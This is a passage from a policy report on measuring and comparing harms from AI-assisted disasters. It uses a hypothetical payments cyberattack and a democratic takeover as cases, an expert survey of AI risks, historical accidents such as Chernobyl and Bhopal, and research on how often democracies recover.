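Lives are even harder to use as a measure. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy, because a free press reports food shortages early and a government facing an election has a strong reason to act. He mainly contrasts independent India with China, where the famine of 1958–61 killed tens of millions of people. Critics cite food crises in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 as counterexamples, but it is debatable whether these were famines in Sen's sense and whether either country was a functioning democracy.

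Even if Sen is right, his claim does not give a number of deaths per index point. Few countries with modern agriculture and trade are likely to have a famine under any government. An analyst could guess that the takeover raises the annual chance of one from zero to 1 in 1,000 and that a famine would kill 500,000 people, which gives 500 expected deaths a year. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the result would be five, and the analyst has no good way to choose between these guesses.

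Sen did not think that democracy prevents every kind of hunger. He and Jean Drèze pointed out that India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, and that the difference amounted to more deaths every eight years than China's great famine had caused. Elections seem to protect people better from sudden, easily photographed disasters than from chronic malnutrition.

These conversions measure some of the consequences of losing democracy but leave out the loss itself. A person who cannot vote, criticise a minister or get a fair trial has lost something even if she is healthy and well paid. Officials can reasonably list the likely effects on income and health beside the fall in the index. But if they convert the whole loss into dollars, they treat political freedom as valuable only because it makes people richer.

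### How much of the harm to attribute to AI

Once officials have measured the total harm, they still need to estimate how much would not have happened without AI. The same procedure works for an outage and for a loss of democracy:

1. Establish what happened, step by step, without assuming that AI was involved.
2. Identify the steps in which someone used AI, and the evidence for each.
3. Estimate what would have happened at those steps if AI had not been available.
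4. Recalculate the harm on that basis and subtract it from the actual harm.
5. Publish a range, with the assumptions behind it, and revise it as evidence appears.

An investigation can stop at the second step if there is no evidence of AI. On present evidence, it would stop there for the November 2026 outages. It would also stop there for the CrowdStrike outage, which a faulty update is enough to explain.

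The third step is the hardest. The table shows how much the answer depends on it in the two invented cases.

| Case | What would have happened without AI | Harm attributable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | The attack fails | 200 million person-days |
| Payments | Payments stop for one day | 150 million person-days |
| Takeover | The score stays at 0.70 | 292.5 million person-index-years |
| Takeover | The government weakens courts and parliament but fails to control elections | About 130 million person-index-years |
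| Takeover | The same fall takes ten years instead of six | 45 million person-index-years |

In the last row, AI only makes the takeover faster. Without AI, the slower takeover would cause a loss of 4.95 index-years over the same sixteen years instead of 5.85, so AI is responsible for the difference of 0.9. The government still uses AI at every stage, but most of the harm would have happened anyway.

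The row about courts and parliament uses V-Dem's formula. If the liberal score falls to 0.46 but the electoral score stays at 0.80, the index ends at 0.45 instead of 0.25, so AI accounts for 0.20 points of the fall. If AI had been the only cause, the index would have fallen by 0.29. Both figures are correct, but only the first fits the definition of attribution used here. They differ because the formula multiplies the two scores together, so analysts who divide a loss between several causes should say which method they used.

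For an outage, investigators can test their assumptions by building a copy of the bank's network, asking skilled human teams to attack it without AI, and comparing the teams' results with those of the real attackers. If no team can stop payments for more than a day, the estimate of 150–200 million person-days is fairly well supported. The test would not show everything, including whether the gang would have attacked at all if it had needed fifty skilled people. Deaths need to be counted separately because they are likely to come late, when people run out of food or medicine. If all twelve deaths happened after the first day, all twelve are attributable to AI in the second row as well as the first.

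Researchers can't build a copy of a country to test how AI affects its democracy. The best substitute is to compare places where the government adopted AI tools at different times, as Beraja and colleagues did when they studied facial recognition in China. Comparisons between countries are less reliable because a government that plans to end elections is more likely to buy surveillance software. The software and the decline in democracy would then appear together even if the software had no effect. As AI spreads, fewer governments without it will also be left for comparison.

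The speed of a decline is not good evidence either, because a government can evidently erode democracy quickly without much help from AI. The takeover case averages a fall of 0.075 a year, less than half the American fall in 2025. Nord and colleagues attribute the American fall to a rapid concentration of power in the presidency and describe its speed as comparable to that of some coups.

Investigators would do better to look for particular steps that would have failed without AI. If leaked records showed that clerks had refused to disqualify opposition candidates and that software had then done it, that would be strong evidence about one election, though the government might have found more obedient clerks. Officials can reasonably record an estimate of AI's share of an outage in a register, with a range, but for a loss of democracy they should record which steps AI made possible and avoid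 giving a percentage.

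## Comparing severity with conventional technological disasters

Officials can measure an outage in person-days and a takeover in index-years, but they can't use those units to compare the severity of the two, or of either one and a reactor explosion. They need a scale that covers several kinds of harm. A recent survey of AI experts used one with separate columns for infrastructure and democratic norms, which lets officials rank the hypothetical outage and takeover among real disasters.

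### A scale with ten columns

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how severe 24 risks from AI could become by 2030. The core team, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, ran the survey in late 2025 and published the results in June 2026.

The scale has five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. For each level, the team gave examples of ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and discrimination. The table shows slightly shortened examples for five of these kinds at the top two levels.

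| Kind of harm | Level 4, severe | Level 5, catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
| Infrastructure | Regional to national collapse, such as a nationwide internet blackout | Continental to global collapse, such as several countries without power |
| Financial loss | $100 million–$10 billion | $100 billion–$10 trillion or more |
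| Democratic norms | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |
| Privacy | Collapse of privacy across a society, with widespread surveillance | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

Level 3 covers 1–99 deaths and losses of $1 million to $100 million. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, published these definitions with the data. If a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied. An attack that killed nobody but cost $200 billion would therefore be rated catastrophic.

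The team designed the scale so that a purely political harm can reach the top level. The experts had to accept this design to answer, so their answers are not evidence that a loss of freedom should count as a catastrophe.

### What the experts predicted

The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one they divided 100 points among the five levels, so an expert who gave 20 points to level 5 thought there was a 20% chance of catastrophe. They did this twice, first assuming governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks, then assuming they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

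Without new measures, the average chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigation, five risks stayed above 10%. Weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, and dangerous capabilities (AI abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm) were each at 12%. Power centralization was at 11%, as was inequality and unemployment. All 24 stayed at 5% or higher.

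The payments case belongs under weapons and cyberattacks, which had a 21% chance of catastrophe without new measures. The takeover case fits best under power centralization, at 18%. But neither figure is the chance of an event like either case.

An expert who gave 18 points to level 5 for power centralization might have been thinking of authoritarian lock-in, $100 billion in losses, or both. The survey did not record which. The team's definition of this risk is partly about wealth, since it covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as the concentration of power. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, mentions the collapse of democratic norms as an example of catastrophic harm, and a hurried reader could mistake 18% for the chance of such a collapse. The experts might have put that chance at 1% or 17%, and the published averages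 don't show which.

The question also let experts add up many smaller losses, because it asked how likely each level of harm was over five years and did not require a single disaster. While testing the scale, the team raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Cybercrime that cost $20 billion a year would still reach the new threshold in five years, without any event that most people would call a catastrophe. California's law avoids this by counting only single incidents.

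Combining the 18 risks into one total would be another mistake. If each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they were independent, but only 10% if they always happened together. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this joint probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. Some risks also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

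### The Delphi method and its limits

The team used the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s for questions with little data. Experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone famous, and reading each other's reasons can clear up misunderstandings about the question.

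The surveyed experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November, they saw charts of the previous round's ratings, along with other experts' written reasons, and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

This procedure can remove confusion, but it doesn't improve anyone's forecasts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the AI risk specialists on their panel had no record of accurate forecasting. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about its dangers. Each expert rated their own field, which may be the one that worries them most. Some groups were small, with 80 experts qualified to rate power centralization and 34 to rate environmental harm.

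An average can also hide disagreement between experts. If a quarter of the experts on power centralization put the chance of catastrophe at 60% and the rest put it at 4%, the average would be 18%, which none of them believed. This matters here because the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

Other forecasts provide only a rough check. Saeri and colleagues found that their results matched those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", so a 10% chance in the survey could be 1% elsewhere. Forecasting tournaments produced much lower figures, of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, but these are hard to compare because the tournaments defined catastrophe more strictly, in one case as 800 million deaths.

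The team argues that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, and cites guidelines for American dams. But engineers can inspect a dam and study records of past dam failures, while the AI experts had no comparable records for most of the 24 risks. The survey is therefore better evidence of what worries experts than of how likely a catastrophe is.

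### Chernobyl, Bhopal and Banqiao

Past accidents might seem easier to score because they have already happened. Yet researchers still disagree about how many people they killed.

On 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. *Chernobyl* (2005), a joint news release from the World Health Organization and its partners, said that scientists had directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to radiation by mid-2005, and that up to 4,000 people could eventually die from it. Nuclear Engineering International explains that the larger figure includes 47 emergency workers and nine children who had already died. The other 3,940 are expected cancer deaths among 586,000 emergency workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas. About a quarter of these people would die of cancer anyway, so the accident would raise their cancer deaths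 by only about 3%, which is hard to detect.

Critics immediately disputed the estimate. Greenpeace's *Whitewashing Chernobyl's impacts* (2005) objected that the underlying reports did not support the official conclusions, and openDemocracy's *Chernobyl's death toll* called the claim of 4,000 deaths untrue. The criticism had some merit, because the news release gave 4,000 as the total although the figure covered only the most exposed groups.

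People farther away received much smaller doses, but there were far more of them. If 500 million people each received 0.5 millisieverts, and the risk of fatal cancer rises by 5% per sievert, the expected number of deaths would be 500 million × 0.0005 × 0.05 = 12,500. In a much more careful calculation in 2006, the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues predicted about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065. Greenpeace estimated about 93,000 the same year. The estimates differ mainly because researchers count different populations and make different assumptions about whether very small doses cause cancer.

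The cost of the Chernobyl disaster is also uncertain, but certainly large. Belarus, which received much of the fallout, estimated its losses over 30 years at $235 billion. More than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe had radioactive caesium above the level scientists use to define contaminated land.

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, which spread across 36 of the city's 56 wards. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, and the national government later used a figure of 5,295 in court. Amnesty International estimated in 2004 that more than 7,000 people had died within days and another 15,000 over the following twenty years. The early deaths were hard to count because nobody kept full records of burials and cremations in the first days, and many victims lived in poor settlements with no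 reliable list of residents. For later deaths, doctors had to judge whether a person's lung disease came from the gas or from another cause, such as tuberculosis.

Union Carbide, the American company whose subsidiary ran the Bhopal plant, paid $470 million in a 1989 settlement. That amount is a poor measure of the damage. The Indian government counted 558,125 injuries in a 2006 affidavit. If all the money had gone to the injured and none to the families of the dead, it would have come to about $840 per injured person.

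In August 1975 a typhoon brought extreme rain to the Chinese province of Henan, and the Banqiao dam collapsed along with dozens of others. The water covered about 12,000 square kilometres. The official death toll is about 26,000, but in 1995 Human Rights Watch reported estimates of about 85,000 deaths from the flood and 145,000 from the epidemics and famine that followed, or 230,000 in total. The Chinese government kept the details secret until 2005, which made both tolls hard to check. Both also include people the storm would have killed even if every dam had held.

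The direct economic loss was nearly 10 billion yuan according to Chinese accounts, or roughly $5 billion at the exchange rate of the time. American prices have risen about sixfold since then, so the loss is about $30 billion in today's money.

### How the disasters score

Saeri and colleagues did not score past events, so the table below is an attempt to apply their definitions. The infrastructure scores are the most debatable because the definitions rely on a few examples, such as power cuts. The financial score for CrowdStrike uses Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses for the largest American companies.

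| Event | Deaths | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democratic norms | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | 4 (3 if only deaths attributed by 2005 count) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Bhopal | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Banqiao | 4 | 4 at 1975 prices, no level at today's | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| CrowdStrike outage | 1 (none confirmed) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Payments case | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Takeover case | 1 | Not stated | 1 | 4 | 4, or 5 if permanent |

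Five of the six events score 4 overall. Level 4 covers about a hundred to a million deaths, so Bhopal gets the same score as a dam failure that may have killed 230,000 people. A computer outage with no confirmed deaths also scores 4. Most people would accept four days without payments to prevent another Bhopal, but officials could not use the overall scores to justify that choice.

Only Chernobyl reaches level 5, and it does so on cost alone. Banqiao ranks lower, even though its official death toll is higher than Cardis's estimate for Chernobyl. This is partly because Belarus added up 30 years of losses while the Chinese figure covers direct damage, and partly because the flood destroyed the homes of poor farmers, which were worth little in dollars. If disasters are scored by their highest column, one in a rich country can outrank a deadlier one in a poor country.

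The financial column also has a gap. Level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. At $1.5 billion a day, the losses in the payments case would pass $10 billion during the seventh day and reach $100 billion on the 67th, so they would fit no level for the two months in between.

Real estimates fall into this gap. In *Extreme cyber-attack could cost as much as Superstorm Sandy* (2017), the London insurance market Lloyd's estimated losses of $53 billion from an attack that took down a cloud provider and $28.7 billion from an attack on widely used operating systems. Neither fits any level, although people who worry about critical systems have these kinds of event in mind.

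The takeover case scores 4 because an authoritarian takeover of one country is an example at that level. The example at level 5 is "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", and it is unclear whether the lock-in must also be global. If one country is enough, the score depends on whether anyone can ever reverse the takeover. The privacy column raises a similar question, because a "total surveillance state" is catastrophic there and the new government might well build one. The country's population hardly affects the score, since a takeover of a country of 500,000 people would also score 4.

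Each row of the scale implies that certain harms are about equally bad. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which equates to $100,000 per death. California's thresholds imply about $20 million per death or serious injury, 200 times as much. Level 4 pairs the end of a country's democracy with a loss of $100 million, which one large company could suffer without most people noticing. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that harms in the same row may not be equally severe, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

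Officials could avoid many of these problems by publishing every column's score and the figures behind it. They would then see that the payments case interrupted a service for about ninety times as many people as Bhopal injured, that Bhopal killed at least 300 times as many people as the payments case, and that none of the accidents scores above 1 for democratic norms. Past coups and dictatorships would be a better comparison for the takeover case than industrial accidents are.

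### A payments attack on the whole world

The payments case is small compared with the worst scenarios that insurers have modelled. *Lloyd's systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn* (2023) describes a hypothetical cyberattack on a major payment system that disrupts business around the world. The Lloyd's insurance market and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that global output losses over five years would range from $2.2 trillion in the mildest version to $16 trillion in the most extreme, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion.

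Even the mildest version of the attack costs 22 times the minimum for a level 5 catastrophe. The average loss is almost 600 times that in the payments case, mostly because the attack affects the whole world instead of 50 million people. The losses per person are much closer, at a little over $400 for the attack and $120 in the payments case.

The Lloyd's paper *Counting the economic cost* assumes that the attack causes a severe shock in the first year and that the economy recovers fully by the third. The loss includes secondary effects, as businesses that depend on payments stop operating and consumers lose confidence. Countries that rely heavily on online shopping and financial services suffer more. The scenario includes no estimate of deaths, although a long stoppage of food and medicine deliveries in many countries could kill many people.

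Lloyd's considers this an extreme outcome because most payment companies run their own software and share little that an attacker could exploit. They also keep card payments largely separate from lending between banks. An attacker would therefore need to break into many different systems. AI tools have made that easier since 2023, though no known AI-assisted attack from 2026 stopped a country's payments.

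The probabilities are harder to interpret because Lloyd's gives the mildest version a 3.32% chance of happening in the next five years but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event. An event that happens once in 30 years on average has about a 3.3% chance of happening each year, or about 16% over five years. Lloyd's puts the expected loss at $140 billion, which is the $3.5 trillion average multiplied by the three versions' combined probability of 3.94%. If these probabilities are yearly, the expected loss over five years would be several times larger.

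The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* notes that the British government has also judged a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely. Lloyd's has a commercial interest in the subject because its market handles more than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premiums. It admits that such attacks have few precedents, which makes their cost and frequency hard to model.

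### Estimating losses from imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make estimates when there are no precedents. It argues that analysts of advanced AI face a deeper problem than missing probabilities, which is that nobody has yet imagined some of the possible disasters. People also tend to assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible.

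They propose that one group write detailed stories about possible catastrophes and that a group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each story is and how much it would cost. The organisers would combine these estimates with data on real disasters, publish the results and start again with a new story.

An American government programme already does something similar for terrorism. One of its scenarios describes a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with radioactive caesium and 100 pounds of TNT, and specifies the wind. Insurers then have to estimate their losses. A scenario for the payments case would need as much detail, such as which systems fail first and how much cash people have at home.

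Carpenter and colleagues model catastrophes as sudden jumps in losses that arrive at random. If λ is the average number of catastrophes of one type per year and ξ is the average loss from each, then:

expected yearly loss = λ × ξ

Suppose underwriters think a national payments stoppage would happen once in 50 years, with a 70% chance of costing about $5 billion, a 25% chance of about $30 billion and a 5% chance of about $200 billion. The average loss per stoppage is 0.70 × 5 + 0.25 × 30 + 0.05 × 200 = $21 billion, so the expected yearly loss is $420 million. Almost half of this comes from the 5% chance of a $200 billion loss. Officials who planned only for a $6 billion stoppage would estimate a yearly loss of $120 million, less than a third of the expected figure.

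A spread of possible losses like this, called a loss distribution, would be more useful for planning than a single score of 4. It also has no gap between $10 billion and $100 billion.

In the model, analysts who study only the past underestimate the yearly loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ on average, where π is the probability that they would have thought of the scenario anyway. If π is 25%, they underestimate the loss in this example by $315 million a year.

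Keeping writers and underwriters apart matters because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. An underwriter who did not write the story may find it easier to say that its chance is close to zero. But Carpenter and colleagues recognise that underwriters can exaggerate too, and that nobody can check an estimated loss against a disaster that never happened. They model the errors as averaging out to zero, which might not hold if every underwriter made the same mistake, such as assuming that shops could go back to cash within a day.

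The method would help much less with the takeover case. Carpenter and colleagues deliberately leave slow changes in risk, such as a six-year decline, out of their estimates. Underwriters can also price damaged buildings and interrupted business, but they have no comparable way to price the loss of an election.

### Whether deaths and lost freedom can share a scale

Better estimates would not satisfy people who think that deaths and lost freedom have no common measure. The philosopher Joseph Raz described a test for this. Someone might be unable to decide whether it would be worse for 10,000 people to die in a chemical accident or for a country of 50 million to lose competitive elections. If the two were equally bad, raising the death toll to 10,100 would make the accident worse than losing elections. Many people would still be unable to decide, which suggests that the harms were not equal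 and that no exact number of deaths matches the loss of elections.

The usual reply is that officials have to choose anyway. A government that can afford only dam repairs or an independent election commission compares the two when it spends the money, even if it never writes the comparison down. Saeri and colleagues take a similar view. They acknowledge that it is hard to say how many deaths equal systematic voter suppression, but they included other kinds of harm because they thought too many of them mattered to leave out. A written scale also lets other people see the comparison and dispute it.

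This reply shows that officials need priorities, but they can set many of them without a common unit of harm. They could require every large dam to meet a safety standard and every election to have an independent count, then use their judgement to divide the remaining money. They need a common unit only when more protection against one harm means less protection against another.

Analysts can test whether the ranking depends on how many deaths they treat as equivalent to the takeover case. At 1,000 deaths, it ranks below Bhopal on any estimate of Bhopal's toll, and at a million it ranks above the highest estimate for Banqiao. Better data on the disasters would not settle which number is right, so elected representatives should debate it openly instead of leaving analysts to decide it when they design a scale.

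## Judging whether the damage can be undone

The takeover case scores 4 on the MIT scale, or 5 if nobody can ever reverse it. Officials ranking it therefore have to forecast how long the damage will last, as well as measure how severe it is.

People use the word "reversible" for several different things. Suppose a fire destroys a village school. The council can rebuild the school, but the children have still missed a year of lessons, and if the fire also killed the village's only builder, the work will take longer. Anyone judging whether a disaster is reversible should ask three questions:

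- Can anyone restore the service or institution?
- Can anyone make good the losses people suffered in the meantime?
- Did the disaster damage the people who would have to do the repairs?

In the payments case, the service is back after the fourth day and the engineers who restored it are unharmed, but the $6 billion of output is still lost. The government could compensate the market traders who lost a week's income, but that would only move the loss to taxpayers. Nobody can bring back the twelve people who died, or those who died at Chernobyl or Bhopal. A register can accurately list the loss of a payments service as reversible, but it shouldn't list a disaster that killed people that way.

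Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions may be responsible for preventing a catastrophe and for recovering from it, so prevention and recovery can fail together. Suppose a country's courts have a 10% chance of failing to stop a takeover and a 10% chance of failing to reverse one. If these failures were independent, the chance of both would be 1%. But a government that has defeated the courts has probably replaced the judges, so the real figure could be close to 10%.

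### Recovery at Chernobyl, Bhopal and Banqiao

The Chernobyl explosion destroyed one of the power station's four reactors. Engineers restarted another in October 1986, just over five months later, and the station produced electricity until December 2000. The land has recovered far more slowly. Ukraine still keeps about 2,600 square kilometres closed to ordinary settlement, and Pripyat, where most of the plant's workers lived, is empty after forty years. Radioactive caesium has a half-life of about 30 years, so roughly 40% of the original amount remains. The amount will fall to 1% about 200 years after the explosion.

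Chernobyl's contamination also outlasted the state that was supposed to clean it up. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and Belarus spent about 22% of its national budget that year on the consequences of the accident. Ukraine needed money from more than 40 countries to put a new steel shelter over the wrecked reactor in 2016. Engineers designed the shelter to last a century, but a drone damaged it in February 2025, during Russia's war against Ukraine.

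At Bhopal the gas dispersed quickly, but survivors have lived with damaged lungs and eyes for decades. The factory also left poisonous waste, some of it from before the leak, which contaminated soil and groundwater nearby. In January 2025, forty years after the disaster, the authorities removed about 337 tonnes of stored waste to be burned. But Indian researchers had estimated in 2010 that the site held about 1.1 million tonnes of contaminated soil. In 2023 India's Supreme Court rejected the government's request for more compensation from Union Carbide's successors.

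After the Banqiao flood, trains on the main line between Beijing and Guangzhou ran again within 18 days. The government finished rebuilding the dam in 1993, 18 years after it collapsed. Either figure is defensible as a single recovery time for Banqiao, so a register should list the railway and the dam separately.

### What turns days into months

A cyberattack usually leaves buildings, cables and staff unharmed, so recovery can be much quicker than after a flood. In December 2015 attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within about six hours by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. But the attackers had also wrecked some of the devices that let operators control substations remotely, so the companies spent months without fully working control systems and were less able to deal with another attack.

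Recovery takes much longer if an attack destroys equipment that is slow to replace. Large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission, can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually build each one to order. In 2024 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the wait for one at 80 to 210 weeks, or about one and a half to four years. Attackers can sometimes destroy heavy equipment without explosives. In a 2007 test, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing its circuit breakers out of step with the grid. A transformer is a different machine, so the test does not show that hackers could destroy hundreds of them. Some American utilities share spare transformers, which would help if an attack destroyed a few but not if it destroyed several hundred.

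Damaged backups can cause a similar delay even when no machine is broken. An attacker who spends a month inside a bank's network before acting may have altered or deleted a month of backups. The bank then has to choose between restoring older records and trusting newer ones that may be false.

Suppose banks in the payments case had also lost ten days of transaction records. If 50 million people each made two payments a day, the banks would have to reconstruct a billion payments. Software might match 99.9% of them with records held by shops and customers. That would leave a million for staff to check, and at 20 minutes each the work would take 1,000 people more than eight weeks. Payments could resume sooner if banks accepted provisional balances, but some customers would spend money they did not have.

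A third cause of delay is that systems may need one another to restart. Most power stations need some electricity to start, grid operators need telephones to coordinate the restart, and telephone masts need power once their batteries run out. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, Spain's grid operator took about 16 hours to restore the transmission network. It used hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power and electricity from France and Morocco. If those countries had also lost power, the restart would have been harder. A failure in several countries can therefore last longer than the same failure in one.

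### NotPetya and the rebuilding of Maersk

NotPetya, which involved no known use of AI, is the best example of an attack that made companies rebuild their networks from scratch. On 27 June 2017, attackers sent malicious software through the update system of an accounting program popular in Ukraine. Britain and the United States later identified the attackers as Russian military intelligence. The software spread by itself through company networks and scrambled the data on each machine. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not recover the data because the attackers had no working way to unlock it.

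The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications, and did so in ten days. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in 2018 that this would normally take six months, and that staff had meanwhile handled about 80% of the usual volume manually.

Maersk's rebuild nearly failed at the start. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, the company kept the directory that controlled access to its network on about 150 servers that copied one another. The copies protected Maersk if one server broke, but NotPetya wiped almost all of them at once. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Without the power cut, Maersk's engineers would have lacked the information they needed to reconnect everything else.

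Maersk put its losses at $250–300 million, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. The drug company Merck spent years in court with insurers who argued that their policies did not cover the attack because it was an act of war. Maersk had restored its network in ten days, but Merck and its insurers did not settle until January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

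### How often declining democracies recover

Democracies can recover from decline, although a country cannot restore its courts from a backup as it could a computer system. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) examines such recoveries from 1900 to 2022. It defines a "democratic turnaround" as a decline in democracy that is closely followed by, and linked to, an improvement. In Zambia, for example, the ruling party restricted free speech and assembly, but the opposition organised against it and won the 2021 election.

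To find turnarounds, the researchers identified declines using V-Dem's usual rule, then looked for a rise of at least 0.10 in the electoral score beginning within five years of the decline's end. They could not check in detail whether every recovery was a reaction to the decline before it, so they relied on the short gap as evidence of a link.

They found 98 turnarounds in 65 countries, so 48% of the 204 finished declines led to one. In 68 of them the country returned to within 0.10 of its earlier score, in 23 it ended up more democratic than before, and in seven it ended substantially lower. The often-quoted finding that 93% restored or improved democracy therefore applies only to declines that led to a turnaround. Among all finished declines, 91 out of 204, or about 45%, ended with democracy restored or improved.

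Democracy usually took longer to recover than to decline. The decline lasted 2.9 years on average, followed by 2.4 years of little change and 3.7 years of recovery. Countries could recover even after becoming autocracies. Of the 44 turnarounds that began in democracies, 39 passed through a period of autocracy, and almost all of those countries became democracies again.

Since the mid-1990s, 32 of 46 finished democratic declines (about 70%) have turned around, compared with 42% before then. The later journal version, *When autocratization is reversed* (2025), adds another year of data and puts the recent share at 73% and the overall share at 52%.

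However, the recent share is probably too high because recoveries enter the count sooner than other outcomes. A country can leave the "ongoing" group as soon as it starts to recover, but one that stays at the bottom is kept in the group for five years. At the end of 2022, 40 declines were still ongoing. Nord and colleagues suggest that about 28 of them could turn around if the trend continues. If none of the 40 did, the share since the mid-1990s would be 32 out of 86, or 37%.

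The five-year limit has the opposite effect because it excludes slower recoveries. Argentina became a democracy after its last military dictatorship ended in 1983, but this does not count as a turnaround because the gap between decline and recovery was six years. V-Dem warned in a 2025 policy brief that reversal becomes "close to impossible" after ten years of autocratization, with Bolivia as a possible exception. That is too strong if it means that democracy can never return after a long dictatorship, since Chile became a democracy again in 1990 after more than sixteen years of military rule.

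The six-year decline in the takeover case is a bad sign. It is twice as long as the study's average and close to the 5.6-year average for the seven countries that recovered only partly. But seven countries are too few to support a precise forecast.

Even a full recovery would leave a large loss. Suppose the country follows the average path after its six-year decline, staying at 0.25 for 2.4 years and then climbing steadily to 0.70 over 3.7 years. It loses 1.35 index-years during the decline, 1.08 at the bottom and 0.83 during the recovery. Across 50 million people, the permanent loss totals about 163 million person-index-years. A new government can release and compensate political prisoners, as Germany does by paying pensions to many people East Germany imprisoned, but it cannot hold the elections they missed.

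### Whether the recoveries last

V-Dem gives Zambia as an example of recovery, but *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) uses it as an example of how recovery stalls. The paper reports that President Hakainde Hichilema's government introduced some reforms after its victory, then restricted opposition parties and passed an intrusive law on cybercrime.

They also looked at countries that went from democracy to authoritarian rule and back. Before 1994, about 82% kept the level of democracy they had regained for at least five years. Since then only two have done so, Mali and Malawi, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. They criticize the word "democratic" too, because in 36 of the 68 turnarounds that restored the earlier level, the country was not a democracy at the start or the end, so "restored" could mean a return to a milder dictatorship.

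A takeover is hard to undo partly because it damages the institutions that would have to repair the harm. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 and promised to limit its powers, but his predecessor's loyalists still worked in many of the bodies he wanted to reform. In Poland, the party that lost power in 2023 had filled the Constitutional Tribunal with its allies, and the tribunal obstructed the new government's changes to public media. Removing such people lawfully is slow. A new government could act faster by breaking the law, but Bianchi and colleagues warn that this would weaken respect for the rules it wants to restore.

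The historical figures also come from countries whose governments could not replace most of their police and officials with software. The jump from 42% to about 70% suggests that the chance of recovery has changed before. Nord and colleagues think superpowers' support for friendly dictators made recovery harder during the Cold War. AI could make it harder again, so an average from the last century is only a starting point for estimating the chance of recovery.

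### The argument that AI could make authoritarian rule permanent

The economist Bryan Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008) is about the most extreme dictatorships, which tried to control every part of life. Caplan starts from the premise that such regimes have had two main weaknesses. Their leaders died and less committed successors took over, and people could always compare their own lives with better ones in freer countries.

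He then argues that both weaknesses could disappear. Better surveillance, techniques for controlling behaviour and longer lives for leaders could deal with dissent and succession. A single world government, or a world in which every government was totalitarian, would remove the comparison. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, reports in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that Caplan put the chance of perpetual totalitarianism at 5% over the next 1,000 years. It thinks the risk is much lower and gives its own "highly simplified" estimate of below 1%.

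Neither number is much use to someone writing a register. A 5% risk over 1,000 years, if spread evenly, is about 1 in 4,000 for any five-year period. But the risk would not be spread evenly if it depended on a technology that might arrive in a particular decade.

In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make a more detailed argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can, would make permanent rule technically possible. They do not claim that it is likely.

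They first argue that AGI could preserve a set of goals exactly. People forget, change their minds and die, while a computer can store many copies of the same instructions and correct errors in them. Suppose each of three copies independently has a 1% chance of corruption in a year. The chance that at least two are corrupted, which would defeat a majority vote, is about 0.03%, and more copies would lower it further. This premise is plausible for accidental errors, but a majority vote would not correct a flaw present in every copy.

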